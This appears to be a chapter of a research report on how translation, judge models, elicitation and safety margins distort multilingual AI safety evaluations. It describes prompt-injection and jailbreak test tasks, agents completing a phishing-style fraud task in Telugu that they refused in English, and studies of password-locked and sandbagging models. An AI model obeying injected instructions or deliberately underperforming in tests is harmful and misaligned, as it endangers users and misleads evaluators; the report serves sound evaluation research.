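Most of the harm rates so far depend on how the request was translated from English and how the reply was graded, usually by a judge model. Suppose the notice request in English is "Write a fake notice from the ward office". If the translator leaves out "fake", the Swahili version describes ordinary office work, and a model that complies looks less safe than it is. If the translation keeps "fake" but the judge model passes the resulting notice because it is polite and well formatted, the model looks safer than it is.

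Government testers recorded such errors in detail in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a test of safeguards that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran alongside its smaller cybersecurity test in Japanese and Korean. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages and sent them, along with the English versions, to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its instructions). A third model graded each answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language then graded the same answers.

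The graders' notes include errors at every step.

| Step | What happened | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay | The request sounds innocent, so compliance reveals little about safeguards |
| Translation | "Hello" became "Helo" in Malay, and the model would not translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word | The refusal has nothing to do with safety |
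| Answer | A Telugu question about a private person's parents produced unrelated text about a film star | The model looks safe |
| Grading | A model answering in French revealed a secret password by saying what the password was not, and the judge model passed it | The model looks safe |
| Grading | The judge accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger but rejected the Farsi version, whose hero had an Afghan name | The model looks unsafe |

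Because these errors push in both directions, an overall rate could come out about right even if many of the individual grades are wrong.

### Literal and adapted translation

Vij and colleagues conclude that literal translation is not good enough. They instructed translators to leave personal names unchanged, which can put Latin-script names inside right-to-left Farsi sentences. The Farsi team could not tell how much this mixing of scripts affected the answers. It had also translated the prompts into formal Farsi, which differs a lot from the language people use when they chat. For a copyright prompt involving T. S. Eliot's poetry, the Cantonese grader, who was working in Canada, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016.

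Adapting a prompt to its local setting avoids these problems but changes the test. In the Network's third joint exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the Hindi team replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which is familiar in India. It also changed some references to international bank account numbers to UPI, India's instant payment system. If a model then refuses less often in Hindi, the cause could be the language or the new details. Literal translation better isolates the effect of language, but adapted prompts are closer to what a local fraudster would ask.

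Machine translation also needed a lot of correction. The Cantonese drafts kept slipping into Mandarin, and the Hindi team still had to revise its drafts heavily after several rounds of improving the translation instructions. Some Telugu prompts were translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any mistake in the English carried over. One native speaker corrected and graded all the Telugu material in the second exercise.

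Measured error rates are often lower than these accounts suggest. Native speakers found few poor translations in *The Masked Advantage*, but those were into English, and translation into a lower-resource language is probably harder. Correcting translations may also matter less for some purposes, such as comparing models. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026), professional translators corrected the Spanish and Basque machine translations of a 500-item test, and the corrections did not systematically favour some models over others.

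This is reassuring for someone picking the best of several models, but less so for a safety evaluator, who compares one model's score with a fixed danger threshold. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* found that models did better on machine translations than on human ones. A shift like that could leave the ranking of the models unchanged and still move one of them across the threshold.

### Results in ten languages

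Human graders found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable across languages, and 73.7% of the other's. The acceptable rate in every language was above 80% for the first model and above 60% for the second, and within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, with about half of the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Swahili for at least one model. The table shows how often the judge model and the human graders disagreed, and how safeguards in each language compared with English.

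| Language | Judge and humans disagreed | Safeguards compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | In Japan's own run, attacks on the model's instructions succeeded 64% of the time against one model (26% in English) and 33% against the other (23%) |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Inconsistent, with some answers too garbled to read |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Weaker in both models |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 answers were acceptable in English but not in Farsi |
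| French | 8.3% | About 1 point apart on average |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 attacks succeeded only in Korean, and 29 only in English |
| Swahili | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points within a category |
| Malay | 5% or less | Generally weaker |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No significant difference on the prompts tested |
| English | 5% or less | – |

English was not the safest language in every category. On privacy, one model's share of acceptable answers was about 8 points lower in English than in the best other language, and the other model's was about 14 points lower.

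All of these rates come from a single run per language. The Network repeated runs in English, Japanese and Chinese and found consistent overall results. But Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models' answers vary more between attempts in lower-resource languages, so those checks offer little assurance about Telugu or Swahili.

### What the judge model missed

The Japanese team gave both models 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and published a full breakdown of the grades.

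| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to the human graders | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable according to the judge model | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |
| Unacceptable, but passed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable, but failed by the judge | 0 | 0 |

The judge missed more than half of the unacceptable answers and never flagged an acceptable one. An evaluator who relied on it would have reported half the true rate of unacceptable answers for Model 1 and just over a third of it for Model 2.

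A simple formula gives the effect of a judge's errors on the reported rate:

measured harm rate = h × d + (1 − h) × f

Here h is the true harm rate, d is the share of harmful answers that the judge detects, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. For Model 1, h is 20.3%, d is 51% and f is zero, so the measured rate is 10.3%. If d differs between languages, the measured rates can rank the languages in the wrong order. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of English requests and 15% of Swahili ones, and the judge detects 90% of the harmful English answers but half of the harmful Swahili ones. The measured rates would be 9% in English and 7.5% in Swahili.

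Something like this may have happened in the exercise. According to the Network's summary, the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages until human reviewers found errors in several, especially Telugu and Farsi.

The judge erred most often when an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful content. It also missed refusals. In Farsi, it usually detected a refusal only at the start of an answer, although Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt no is impolite. It labelled a Swahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. The disagreement rates above may include disputes over refusals as well as harm, because the French team reports 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable.

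The human grades are also imperfect. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The Japanese graders could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. If so, the judge missed even more than the table shows.

### Fraud and leaked information

The third exercise tested agents. Seah and colleagues report 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in each of nine languages, including English, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu. Two models acted as agents with simulated tools, a large closed-weight model (A) and a smaller open-weight one (B). Each task was one of three kinds:

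- In a malicious task, the user asks for something harmful, and the agent passes only if it refuses.
- In an injection task, the user's request is harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden harmful instruction. The agent passes if it does not follow that instruction.
- In an ambiguous task, the request is harmless but vague or risky, and the agent passes if it completes the task safely or asks for clarification.

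Human graders passed an average of 46% of model A's runs and 23% of model B's. Across languages, the rates ranged from 33% to 57% for A and from 14% to 35% for B. English was the safest language for A but not for B. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

The Korean result is clearer because graders compared matched pairs of runs in the two languages. Fifty pairs passed only in English and nine only in Korean. The agents stopped to ask for confirmation more often in English and tended to go ahead in Korean.

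Poor command of a language can raise or lower the pass rate. Model B's pass rate on the leakage tasks was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that graded the tasks thinks this was because the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and expects safety in Farsi to fall as models improve. In Telugu, the agents failed for technical reasons in 14% (model A) and 18% (model B) of leakage tasks, compared with 1.3% and 11.6% in English. When the request was harmless, such a failure counted against the agent, even though it was not a safety failure.

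Some of these failures came from the test itself. The teams translated about 1,000 tools, and an agent could fail because the name in a task no longer matched the name in the tool. In one Hindi task, one agent translated the names into English and failed, while the other kept them in Hindi and succeeded. Test environments can also be faulty without translation. In the exercise's separate cybersecurity strand, which varied settings such as the token limit rather than the language, two models ran into faults such as missing files on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

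Two judge models graded the agents: a large closed-weight model (C) and a smaller open-weight model (D) whose developer supports only English. Depending on the language, C disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and D on 23% to 41%. Several national teams published separate rates for fraud and leakage.

| Language | Fraud: C / D (%) | Leakage: C / D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 12 / 16 | 20 / 34 |
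| French | 10 / 14 | 20 / 34 |
| Korean | 9 / 16 | 25 / 28 |
| Hindi | 27 / 44 | 25 / 52 |
| Swahili | 30 / 38 | 45 / 45 |
| Mandarin | 34 / 45 | 52 / 65 |

The teams probably did not all count disagreements the same way. For example, the Mandarin rates are well above the overall range, partly because the humans could not assess some of the runs. It is therefore safer to compare judges within a row than to compare rows.

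Disagreement between the judges and human graders in Swahili was 5% or less in the second exercise and around 40% in the third. The third exercise tested agents, whose actions are harder to grade than chat answers, and it used different judges and tasks. The organisers had also moved the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet after complaints about the earlier round, so some of the increase may reflect more independent human grading.

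The judges were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, a human would fail it for partial compliance but a judge would pass it. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the humans. Leniency also varied with the kind of task. In Japanese, judge C passed one agent 14 points more often than humans did on malicious tasks, but 29 points less often on injection tasks.

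Judge C reversed a comparison between languages. On the ambiguous tasks, humans passed one of the agents 28% of the time in English and 35% in Japanese, while the judge passed it 72% and 48% of the time. There were only 25 such tasks per language, so the figures are imprecise, but an evaluator using the judge would have concluded that the agent was much less safe in Japanese.

### The language of the grading instructions

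For the third exercise, the organisers machine-translated the agents' system prompts and the judges' grading instructions into the language of each task to see how this affected the agents' output and the judges' reasoning. The clearest change was in the language of the judges' explanations. Given Farsi instructions, judge C explained its verdicts in Farsi and judge D in English. Given Hindi instructions, both usually used English. Seah and colleagues do not report how the judges graded the same answers with English instructions, so the effect on accuracy remains unknown. Judge D correctly failed an agent on one fraud task in English and passed it on the Telugu version, but the task, the answer and the instructions had all changed language.

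Zubiaga and colleagues ran this kind of comparison with small judge models (8 billion parameters) that they trained to score answers from 1 to 5. The questions and answers were in Spanish or Basque, and the scoring rubric and other instructions were either in the same language or in English. On a test similar to the training data, the judges' scores matched the reference scores more closely when the instructions were in English. Training with English instructions also helped. When tested with English instructions, judges trained that way reached a correlation of 0.73 with the reference scores, compared with 0.56 for judges trained on fully translated material.

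This is probably because a rubric depends on fine distinctions, such as the difference between a 3 and a 4, which these models follow better in English and which translation can blur. But GPT-4o wrote the test answers to fit given scores, so the test measures agreement with those scores rather than with human opinion. On a second test, scored by people, most combinations of instruction languages differed only slightly.

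Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) found in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* that the best instruction language depends on which model is grading. They had four open-weight models grade texts in 27 languages on a five-point scale. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers, which deserve high scores. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Swahili, the changes were +1.33 and −1.20. Part of Gemma's gain corrected scores that had been too low. With plain English instructions, it gave human-written answers to questions an average of only 2.29.

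For translations involving African languages, Mehrabi and colleagues could also compare the judges' scores with human scores. The table shows the rank correlation, where 1 means the judge and the humans ranked all the translations in the same order.

| Judge | English instructions | Translated instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.36 |
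| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Translated instructions helped three of the four judges, though the gains for the Qwen models were tiny. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, so bad translations may explain part of Aya's loss. These results don't show that judges generally grade better in English. An English rubric is a reasonable starting point, particularly when nobody can check a translated one, but an evaluator has to test it on the judge they plan to use. None of the four judges agreed closely with the humans with either English or translated instructions.

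The best language for grading can differ from the best language for eliciting an answer. Strong models often recall local facts better in the local language, but a judge may find it easier to apply a rubric in English. An evaluator could therefore reasonably ask for the notice in Swahili and grade the Swahili draft with an English rubric. However, the judge also needs local knowledge to notice that the draft gives the wrong name for the ward office.

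Translating the draft itself into English before grading is riskier. In the study by Mehrabi and colleagues, all four judges agreed less with humans when the draft was translated than when only the instructions were in English. The judges were grading translations, so a further translation could easily hide the faults. Likewise, a stiff Swahili notice might read perfectly well in English.

Few researchers check any of this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) found 650 papers that mentioned judge models in a large archive of language-technology research. Only 33 of them used judges to grade work in multilingual or lower-resource settings, and most of those relied on a single judge. According to the survey, judges also often overestimate performance in lower-resource languages. On a capability test, such overestimates would make a model look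 more dangerous than it is, whereas the lenient judges in the joint exercises made models look safer. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that 10% to 14% of a judge's verdicts flipped when the language conditions changed, despite instructions not to favour any language.

### Test items the model has already seen

A translated test can also inherit a flaw from the original if the questions were in the model's training data. Both joint exercises took most of their items from public benchmarks, which may end up in that data. A developer who searches the data for exact copies of an English test will not find a Swahili translation of it. A model that has memorised an English question may also recognise it in Swahili.

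Suppose a model can solve 50% of a set of questions in English and 40% in Swahili without having seen them. It has also memorised the answers to 20% of the questions in English, and half of those carry over to Swahili. It would score 20 + (0.5 × 80) = 60% in English and 10 + (0.4 × 90) = 46% in Swahili. Memorisation inflates both scores and widens the gap between them from 10 to 14 points, which gives the evaluator a misleading reason to test only in English.

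On a capability test, this error is at least cautious, because the model looks more able than it is, but a leaked refusal test makes the model look safer than it is. If a developer trained a model to refuse the published English requests, it would refuse them more reliably than new requests of the same kind. Translated versions of the requests might reveal part of the problem, because refusal often carries over poorly to other languages.

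Writing new items avoids this problem. Kenya's team wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise. In one, the agent had to pose as a phone company's customer service and get a customer to change a payment PIN through a fake link. Both agents refused this task in English but completed it in Telugu.

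## How the gaps add up to a falsely safe result

Weak elicitation, an unsuitable test language and an unreliable grader can all distort the same score, and so can luck in the choice of test questions. The measured score combines them:

measured score = R − E − L + G + ε

- R is the reachable score, the best that a determined user could get with realistic effort, in whichever language works better, as marked by a faultless grader.
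- E is the shortfall from weak elicitation, such as a clumsy prompt, missing tools or too little computing time.
- L is the shortfall from testing in the language that works less well.
- G is grading bias, which is positive when the grader passes bad answers and negative when the grader fails good ones.
- ε is sampling noise, which comes from the particular questions in the test and from the model's varying answers to them.

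E and L together make up the elicitation gap, because language is one of the settings a user can choose. If a model scores 9 points higher in Swahili than in English, L is 9 points for an English test and zero for a Swahili one.

In the notice case, the measured score was 15% and the best set-up within the fraudster's reach would have given 60%. Weak elicitation might account for 15 points of the 45-point difference, language for 25 and an overly strict reviewer for 5. But it might just as well be 40 points from weak elicitation and 5 from language. An evaluator can't tell which breakdown is right from the score alone.

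Adding test items shrinks only ε. For a success rate p on n independent items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), so the evaluator needs four times as many items to halve it. The other terms stay the same size, because a bad prompt or a lenient grader affects the added items as much as the original ones.

Rerunning old items also helps less than adding new ones. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. An evaluator who runs the same 200 questions fifty times will know the benchmark accuracy very precisely but will remain uncertain about the generalized accuracy until they add more questions.

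### A threshold at 70%

GPT-5.5 scored 63.4% in English and 72.5% in the original languages on the most local questions in INCLUDE-2.0. Suppose that the danger threshold is 70% and that these two figures are the model's true success rates. The 95% interval around an English score from 200 items is then

63.4% ± 1.96 × √(0.634 × 0.366 / 200) = 63.4% ± 6.7 points

The table compares tests of 200 and 2,000 items in each language.

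| Test language | 95% interval, 200 items | 95% interval, 2,000 items | Chance of a score below 70%, 200 items | Chance of a score below 70%, 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57–70% | 61–66% | 97% | almost 100% |
| Original language | 66–79% | 71–74% | 19% | under 1% |

In the original language, a small test has about a one in five chance of wrongly placing the model below the threshold, and a larger test nearly removes that risk. In English, the larger test makes this error nearly certain and also makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong result.

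A common safeguard against noise makes this worse. Under an example protocol that METR published in 2024, evaluators who need 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold should rerun all the tasks until the confidence interval no longer includes the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. With 200 English items, the interval reaches 70.1%, so the evaluator would have to keep testing. After enough reruns, the whole interval would lie below 70% and the model would pass. The extra testing reduces noise, but it can't correct for L.

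The 72.5% is probably below the reachable score too. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to low, so E is probably above zero in both languages. The model also answered some local questions correctly only in English, so asking in both languages would have elicited more correct answers.

### Why percentage points do not add

The equation is exact if the evaluator measures each shortfall in turn, starting from where the last one ended, but it goes wrong if they measure the shortfalls separately and add them up. Suppose one experiment finds that using the local language raises the score by 9 points, and another finds that better elicitation raises it by 16. Together they may raise it by less than 25 points, because a model that already gets most questions right has few left to gain.

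Using log-odds avoids this problem when the two effects are independent. In log-odds, GPT-5.5's English score is ln(0.634 / 0.366) = 0.55 and its original-language score is 0.97, so the language gap is 0.42. Suppose better elicitation adds an invented 0.80 in either language. The table applies both gains to GPT-5.5 and to an invented model that scores 10%.

| Starting score | Local language only | Better elicitation only | Both | Both, if points simply added |
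|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| 10.0% | 14.5% | 19.8% | 27.3% | 24.3% |

Adding points overstates the combined gain for the stronger model and understates it for the weaker one. The second error is more worrying because many tests of dangerous capabilities are so hard that models score low on them, and an evaluator who adds up small gaps on those tests will underestimate their combined effect.

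Log-odds also fail to add if better elicitation is worth more in one language than in the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, and the usual way to write it is

log-odds of success = a + b × S + c × V + d × S × V

S is 1 when elicitation is strong and 0 when it is weak, and V is 1 for the local language and 0 for English. In the example, a is 0.55, b is 0.80 and c is 0.42. The last coefficient, d, is the interaction. With strong elicitation, the English score is 79.4% whatever d is, but the local-language score changes:

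| Interaction (d) | Local language, strong elicitation | Language gap, strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 81.3% | 1.9 points |
| 0 | 85.4% | 6.0 points |
| +0.3 | 88.8% | 9.4 points |

A negative interaction is plausible when extra effort helps the model in the same way as the local language. For example, a model with more time to think might work out which Swahili term an English question refers to. A positive interaction is plausible when the test gives the model too few resources to work in the local language. Reasoning in lower-resource languages takes more tokens, so raising a tight token limit could help most in those languages.

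In the last row, the gap is almost the same as the 9.1 points that GPT-5.5 showed with weak elicitation, but in log-odds it has grown from 0.42 to 0.72. An evaluator who compared only the gaps in points might conclude that elicitation and language don't interact.

Romanou and colleagues fitted a model of this form, with the size of the language model in place of elicitation. They used only open-weight models and questions with no regional content. Larger models scored higher, and models did worse in the original language than in English. The interaction was slightly positive, which would mean the gap narrows with size, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

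Interactions are hard to detect because each one is a difference between two differences. With scores around 75% and separate items in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 12 points with 200 items per condition and about 4 points with 2,000. Using the same items in every condition helps, particularly if the analysis also estimates how hard each item is. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends a family of models that estimates item difficulty and shows how much each source contributes to the variation in scores.

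### Small losses over many steps

If one mistake ruins a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time in one language will finish the task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If it gets each step right 90% of the time in another language, it will finish about 35% of the time. An evaluator who tested only single steps would see a gap of 5 points between the languages and might ignore it, although the gap on the whole task is 25 points. If the danger threshold were a 50% success rate on the whole task, the model would exceed it in the first language but look safe if tested only in the second.

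Sampling noise also compounds. A score of 95% on 200 single-step items has a 95% interval of about 92% to 98%, which becomes 43% to 82% for completing ten steps in a row. Testing single steps takes fewer resources than testing whole tasks, but the evaluator needs far more items to predict the outcome of a whole task precisely.

Such chains can be long. In a test built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a simulated attack on a corporate network takes 32 steps. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, released in August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. The best single run completed 22.

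If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 9.8 steps would imply a success rate of about 91% per step. If working in another language lowered that rate to 86%, the average would fall to about 6 steps, a loss of more than a third. Real steps differ in difficulty, so this calculation only shows the scale of the effect.

The gaps compound much less when an agent can notice a mistake and try again. With one retry per step, the per-step success rates of 95% and 90% become 99.75% and 99%, and the agent completes the ten-step task 98% and 90% of the time. The gap in task success shrinks from 25 percentage points to 7, although in log-odds it widens from about 1.0 to 1.4. The retry helps only if the agent notices its mistake, which it may not do after searching in the wrong language.

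### Where the safety margin came from

Evaluators usually allow for E by adding a safety margin to the score before comparing it with the threshold. METR's 2024 protocol makes this a separate step, in which the evaluator adjusts the score for further elicitation and for other changes that could follow the decision, such as outsiders fine-tuning a model after its release.

To estimate how large the adjustment should be, METR measured how much post-training, the training that follows initial training on text, improved GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including small programming jobs, online research and rough numerical estimates. In a simple agent set-up, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR calculated the gain as 26 percentage points before rounding, about the same as the gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in its strongest set-up.

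METR then tried to improve the agent itself by adding tools, rewriting the prompts and training a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that dramatic gains are hard to get from a model that has already been competently trained as an agent.

That suggested a margin of about 8 points, but METR warned against relying on the exact number. It had favoured tasks whose difficulty would separate these agents, which probably inflated the gains. On the other hand, it couldn't work directly on the model's weights, and it left out many obvious techniques. Two popular agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a careless set-up could easily have hidden part of the model's ability.

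Even if 8 points was right for those tasks, it isn't a general rule. A rise from 30% to 38% is a shift of 0.36 in log-odds. The same shift would raise a score of 63% by about 8 points, but a score of 5% by only 2 points.

The idea has since entered regulation. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to include a safety margin whenever they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments, but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be.

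Developers' own descriptions can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 25% for explaining how it allows for improvements after training. The developer's framework mentions a "safety buffer" but doesn't specify which improvements it covers.

### What later elicitation studies found

Other work from the time of METR's study suggested larger gains. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as tool use and better prompting, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement as each one. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

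METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but newer models keep improving far beyond that. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks became solvable only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be about six times the shift in log-odds that METR got from improving its agent. An attempt at the 50 million limit cost only about $10 on average.

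*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found an effect in the same direction in four agent systems on four benchmarks. Every system produced better solutions as its budget grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, although the gains eventually diminished. If a model's score is still rising when a test ends, the test gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

Another group of studies hid abilities in models to see which techniques would recover them. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow subject area. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a judgement of each answer's quality, also often worked but was less reliable.

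*The Elicitation Game* (2025) added models with a lock that was harder to break. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the models with the stronger lock. An evaluator who relied on prompting for the programming task because it had worked on multiple-choice questions would have missed what those models could do.

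These password locks resemble a language gap because the right prompt brings out an ability that other prompts miss. For example, a model may recall the name of the ward office only when asked in Swahili, which everyone in the town speaks. But a real language gap is partial, and nobody put it there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), on models that deliberately underperform in tests, cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for reasons of their own. Abilities that are hard to reach because of how a model learned a language may also be harder to elicit than password-locked ones.

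### Carrying a margin into another language

A margin measured in English could carry over to Swahili if elicitation raised performance equally in both languages, at least in log-odds. Evidence from other changes of setting makes this doubtful. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger token budgets than evaluators typically use, with the same software throughout. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain from the typical budget to the large one.

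| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
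| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |

A margin measured on HealthBench would have been almost useless for Humanity's Last Exam. The gain also varied widely between models within a single benchmark, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around the average on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues did not vary the language, but if the gain depends this much on the kind of task and the model, an evaluator should not assume it is the same in Swahili.

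Last year's margin is also probably too small for this year's model, because newer models generally gain more from a bigger token budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the strongest models, and from 40 minutes to 4 hours for another recent model.

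AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* supports the same caution, describing current elicitation methods as often inconsistent and "poorly transferable across models and tasks". Prompts and examples polished on English tasks could easily be less effective in translation. Then the English result would come close to the model's best performance, but the Swahili result would have a larger E than the English margin covers.

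Some evidence suggests that elicitation transfers between languages. The s1 models were fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples in English and improved on school maths in Swahili. This may not hold for elicitation methods other than fine-tuning, or for tasks that, unlike maths, need local knowledge. The safest reading is that an English margin gives a rough first guess for another language, and that the evaluator should use a wider one until someone has measured the gain in that language.

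METR's protocol also includes a simple check for under-elicitation, which is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the score. Another team could have improved GPT-5.5's score on local questions by asking them in the original language, so the English test was under-elicited by that standard, even without considering tools or token budgets.

### Would a large enough margin be enough?

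Testing in many languages is expensive, so an evaluator might prefer to test in English and add a generous margin. If the margin is larger than E and L combined, with some allowance for grading and noise, a falsely safe result is very unlikely, but a margin that is too large will cause false alarms.

On the most local questions in INCLUDE-2.0, with a threshold of 70% and an 8-point margin on the English score, only two of the 23 models compared end up above the threshold: Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. They are also the only two that score above 70% in the original languages, so testing in English and applying the margin gives the right verdict for every model.

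An 8-point margin added to the English scores makes up for the language gap, but it then leaves no allowance for weak elicitation. Suppose that better elicitation would also add 8 points to every model's score in the original languages. Claude Opus 4.7 would then reach 75.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 70.5%, so four models would be over the threshold. The English scores plus 8 points still put only two over it. A 16-point margin would flag exactly the right four, but to choose it, the evaluator would need to know that language made a difference of about 8 points on these questions, which was found only by testing in both languages.

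Without such a measurement, the evaluator would have to guess, and a cautious guess causes false alarms. With a 25-point margin and the original 70% threshold, eight models would count as dangerous. Six of them score below 70% in both languages, including Llama 3.1-70B, which gets about 45% in each. A developer with that many false alarms would have good reason to ignore the test or argue for a smaller margin.

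An average over languages is also a weak guide to any one language. GPT-5.5 had the highest average when the questions were in English, but another model beat it on the questions from 63 of the 91 languages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average in the original languages, but other models beat it in 36 of them, although the difference was statistically clear in only 8. If the ranking of models varies this much by language, a margin based on the average gap will be too small for some languages and too large for others.

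Some gaps are too large for any usable margin to cover. Changing the question's language shifted models' answers by 56 points when documents contradicted each other, and a 5-point gap per step compounded to 25 points. Refusal tests can be even worse. Grok-4.20's harm rate was about 3% on the American requests, which were in English, and up to 48% on those for other countries. A margin wide enough to cover that difference would fail nearly every model.

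A margin can therefore reasonably replace testing in a given language only if earlier tests on similar tasks and models have shown how large the language gap is likely to be. Margins can thus reduce the number of language tests needed, but some testing is still necessary.

### When a test overstates the risk

Several of these corrections can raise a score above what a real user would get. METR notes that following its guidelines can overestimate a model's abilities if the evaluator treats a real failure as a spurious one. For example, telling the agent which values a records tool accepts fixes a flaw in the test, but also giving it the correct name of the ward office would supply the knowledge the test was meant to measure.

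Generous scoring has a similar effect. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submitted answers was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, which is closer to ordinary use, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. A fraudster who lives in the town can give that feedback by rejecting bad drafts of the notice, but someone running the same fraud from abroad can't if they don't know Swahili.

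Taking the highest score from many set-ups biases the result upward, because of sampling noise. Suppose a model's true success rate is 66% in each of ten set-ups, and the evaluator tests each on 200 new items. Each set-up has about a 13% chance of scoring 70% or more, so the chance that at least one does is about 76%. With 2,000 items per set-up, that chance is well under 1%. Unlike E and L, this error shrinks as the number of items grows. An evaluator can also avoid it by choosing the best set-up on one batch of items and scoring it on another.

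Fine-tuning raises a harder problem, because it can teach a model something new as well as bring out what it already knew. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training is not enough to tell which has happened. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. If an evaluator fine-tuned a model on hundreds of notices written by Tanzanian officials, a high score might mostly reflect what the model learned from the notices. Whether the score overstates the risk depends on whether a fraudster could collect the same material and afford the training.

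An English test can also overstate the risk from users who don't speak English. Most open-weight models do better in English, even on local questions, so a Swahili speaker who prompts one in Swahili will get less help than the English score suggests. The difference may be small, because the user could translate the request with free software.

An overstated risk is more likely to be corrected than an understated one. METR's protocol says that when a model crosses a threshold of concern, the right response will often be to pause and build better tests, and those tests may show that the alarm was false. A falsely safe result gives nobody a reason to test again. The Code of Practice does require developers to update their assessment if serious incidents occur or new evidence undermines their tests, but by then the model may already be in use.

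## Ways to close the gap in an evaluation

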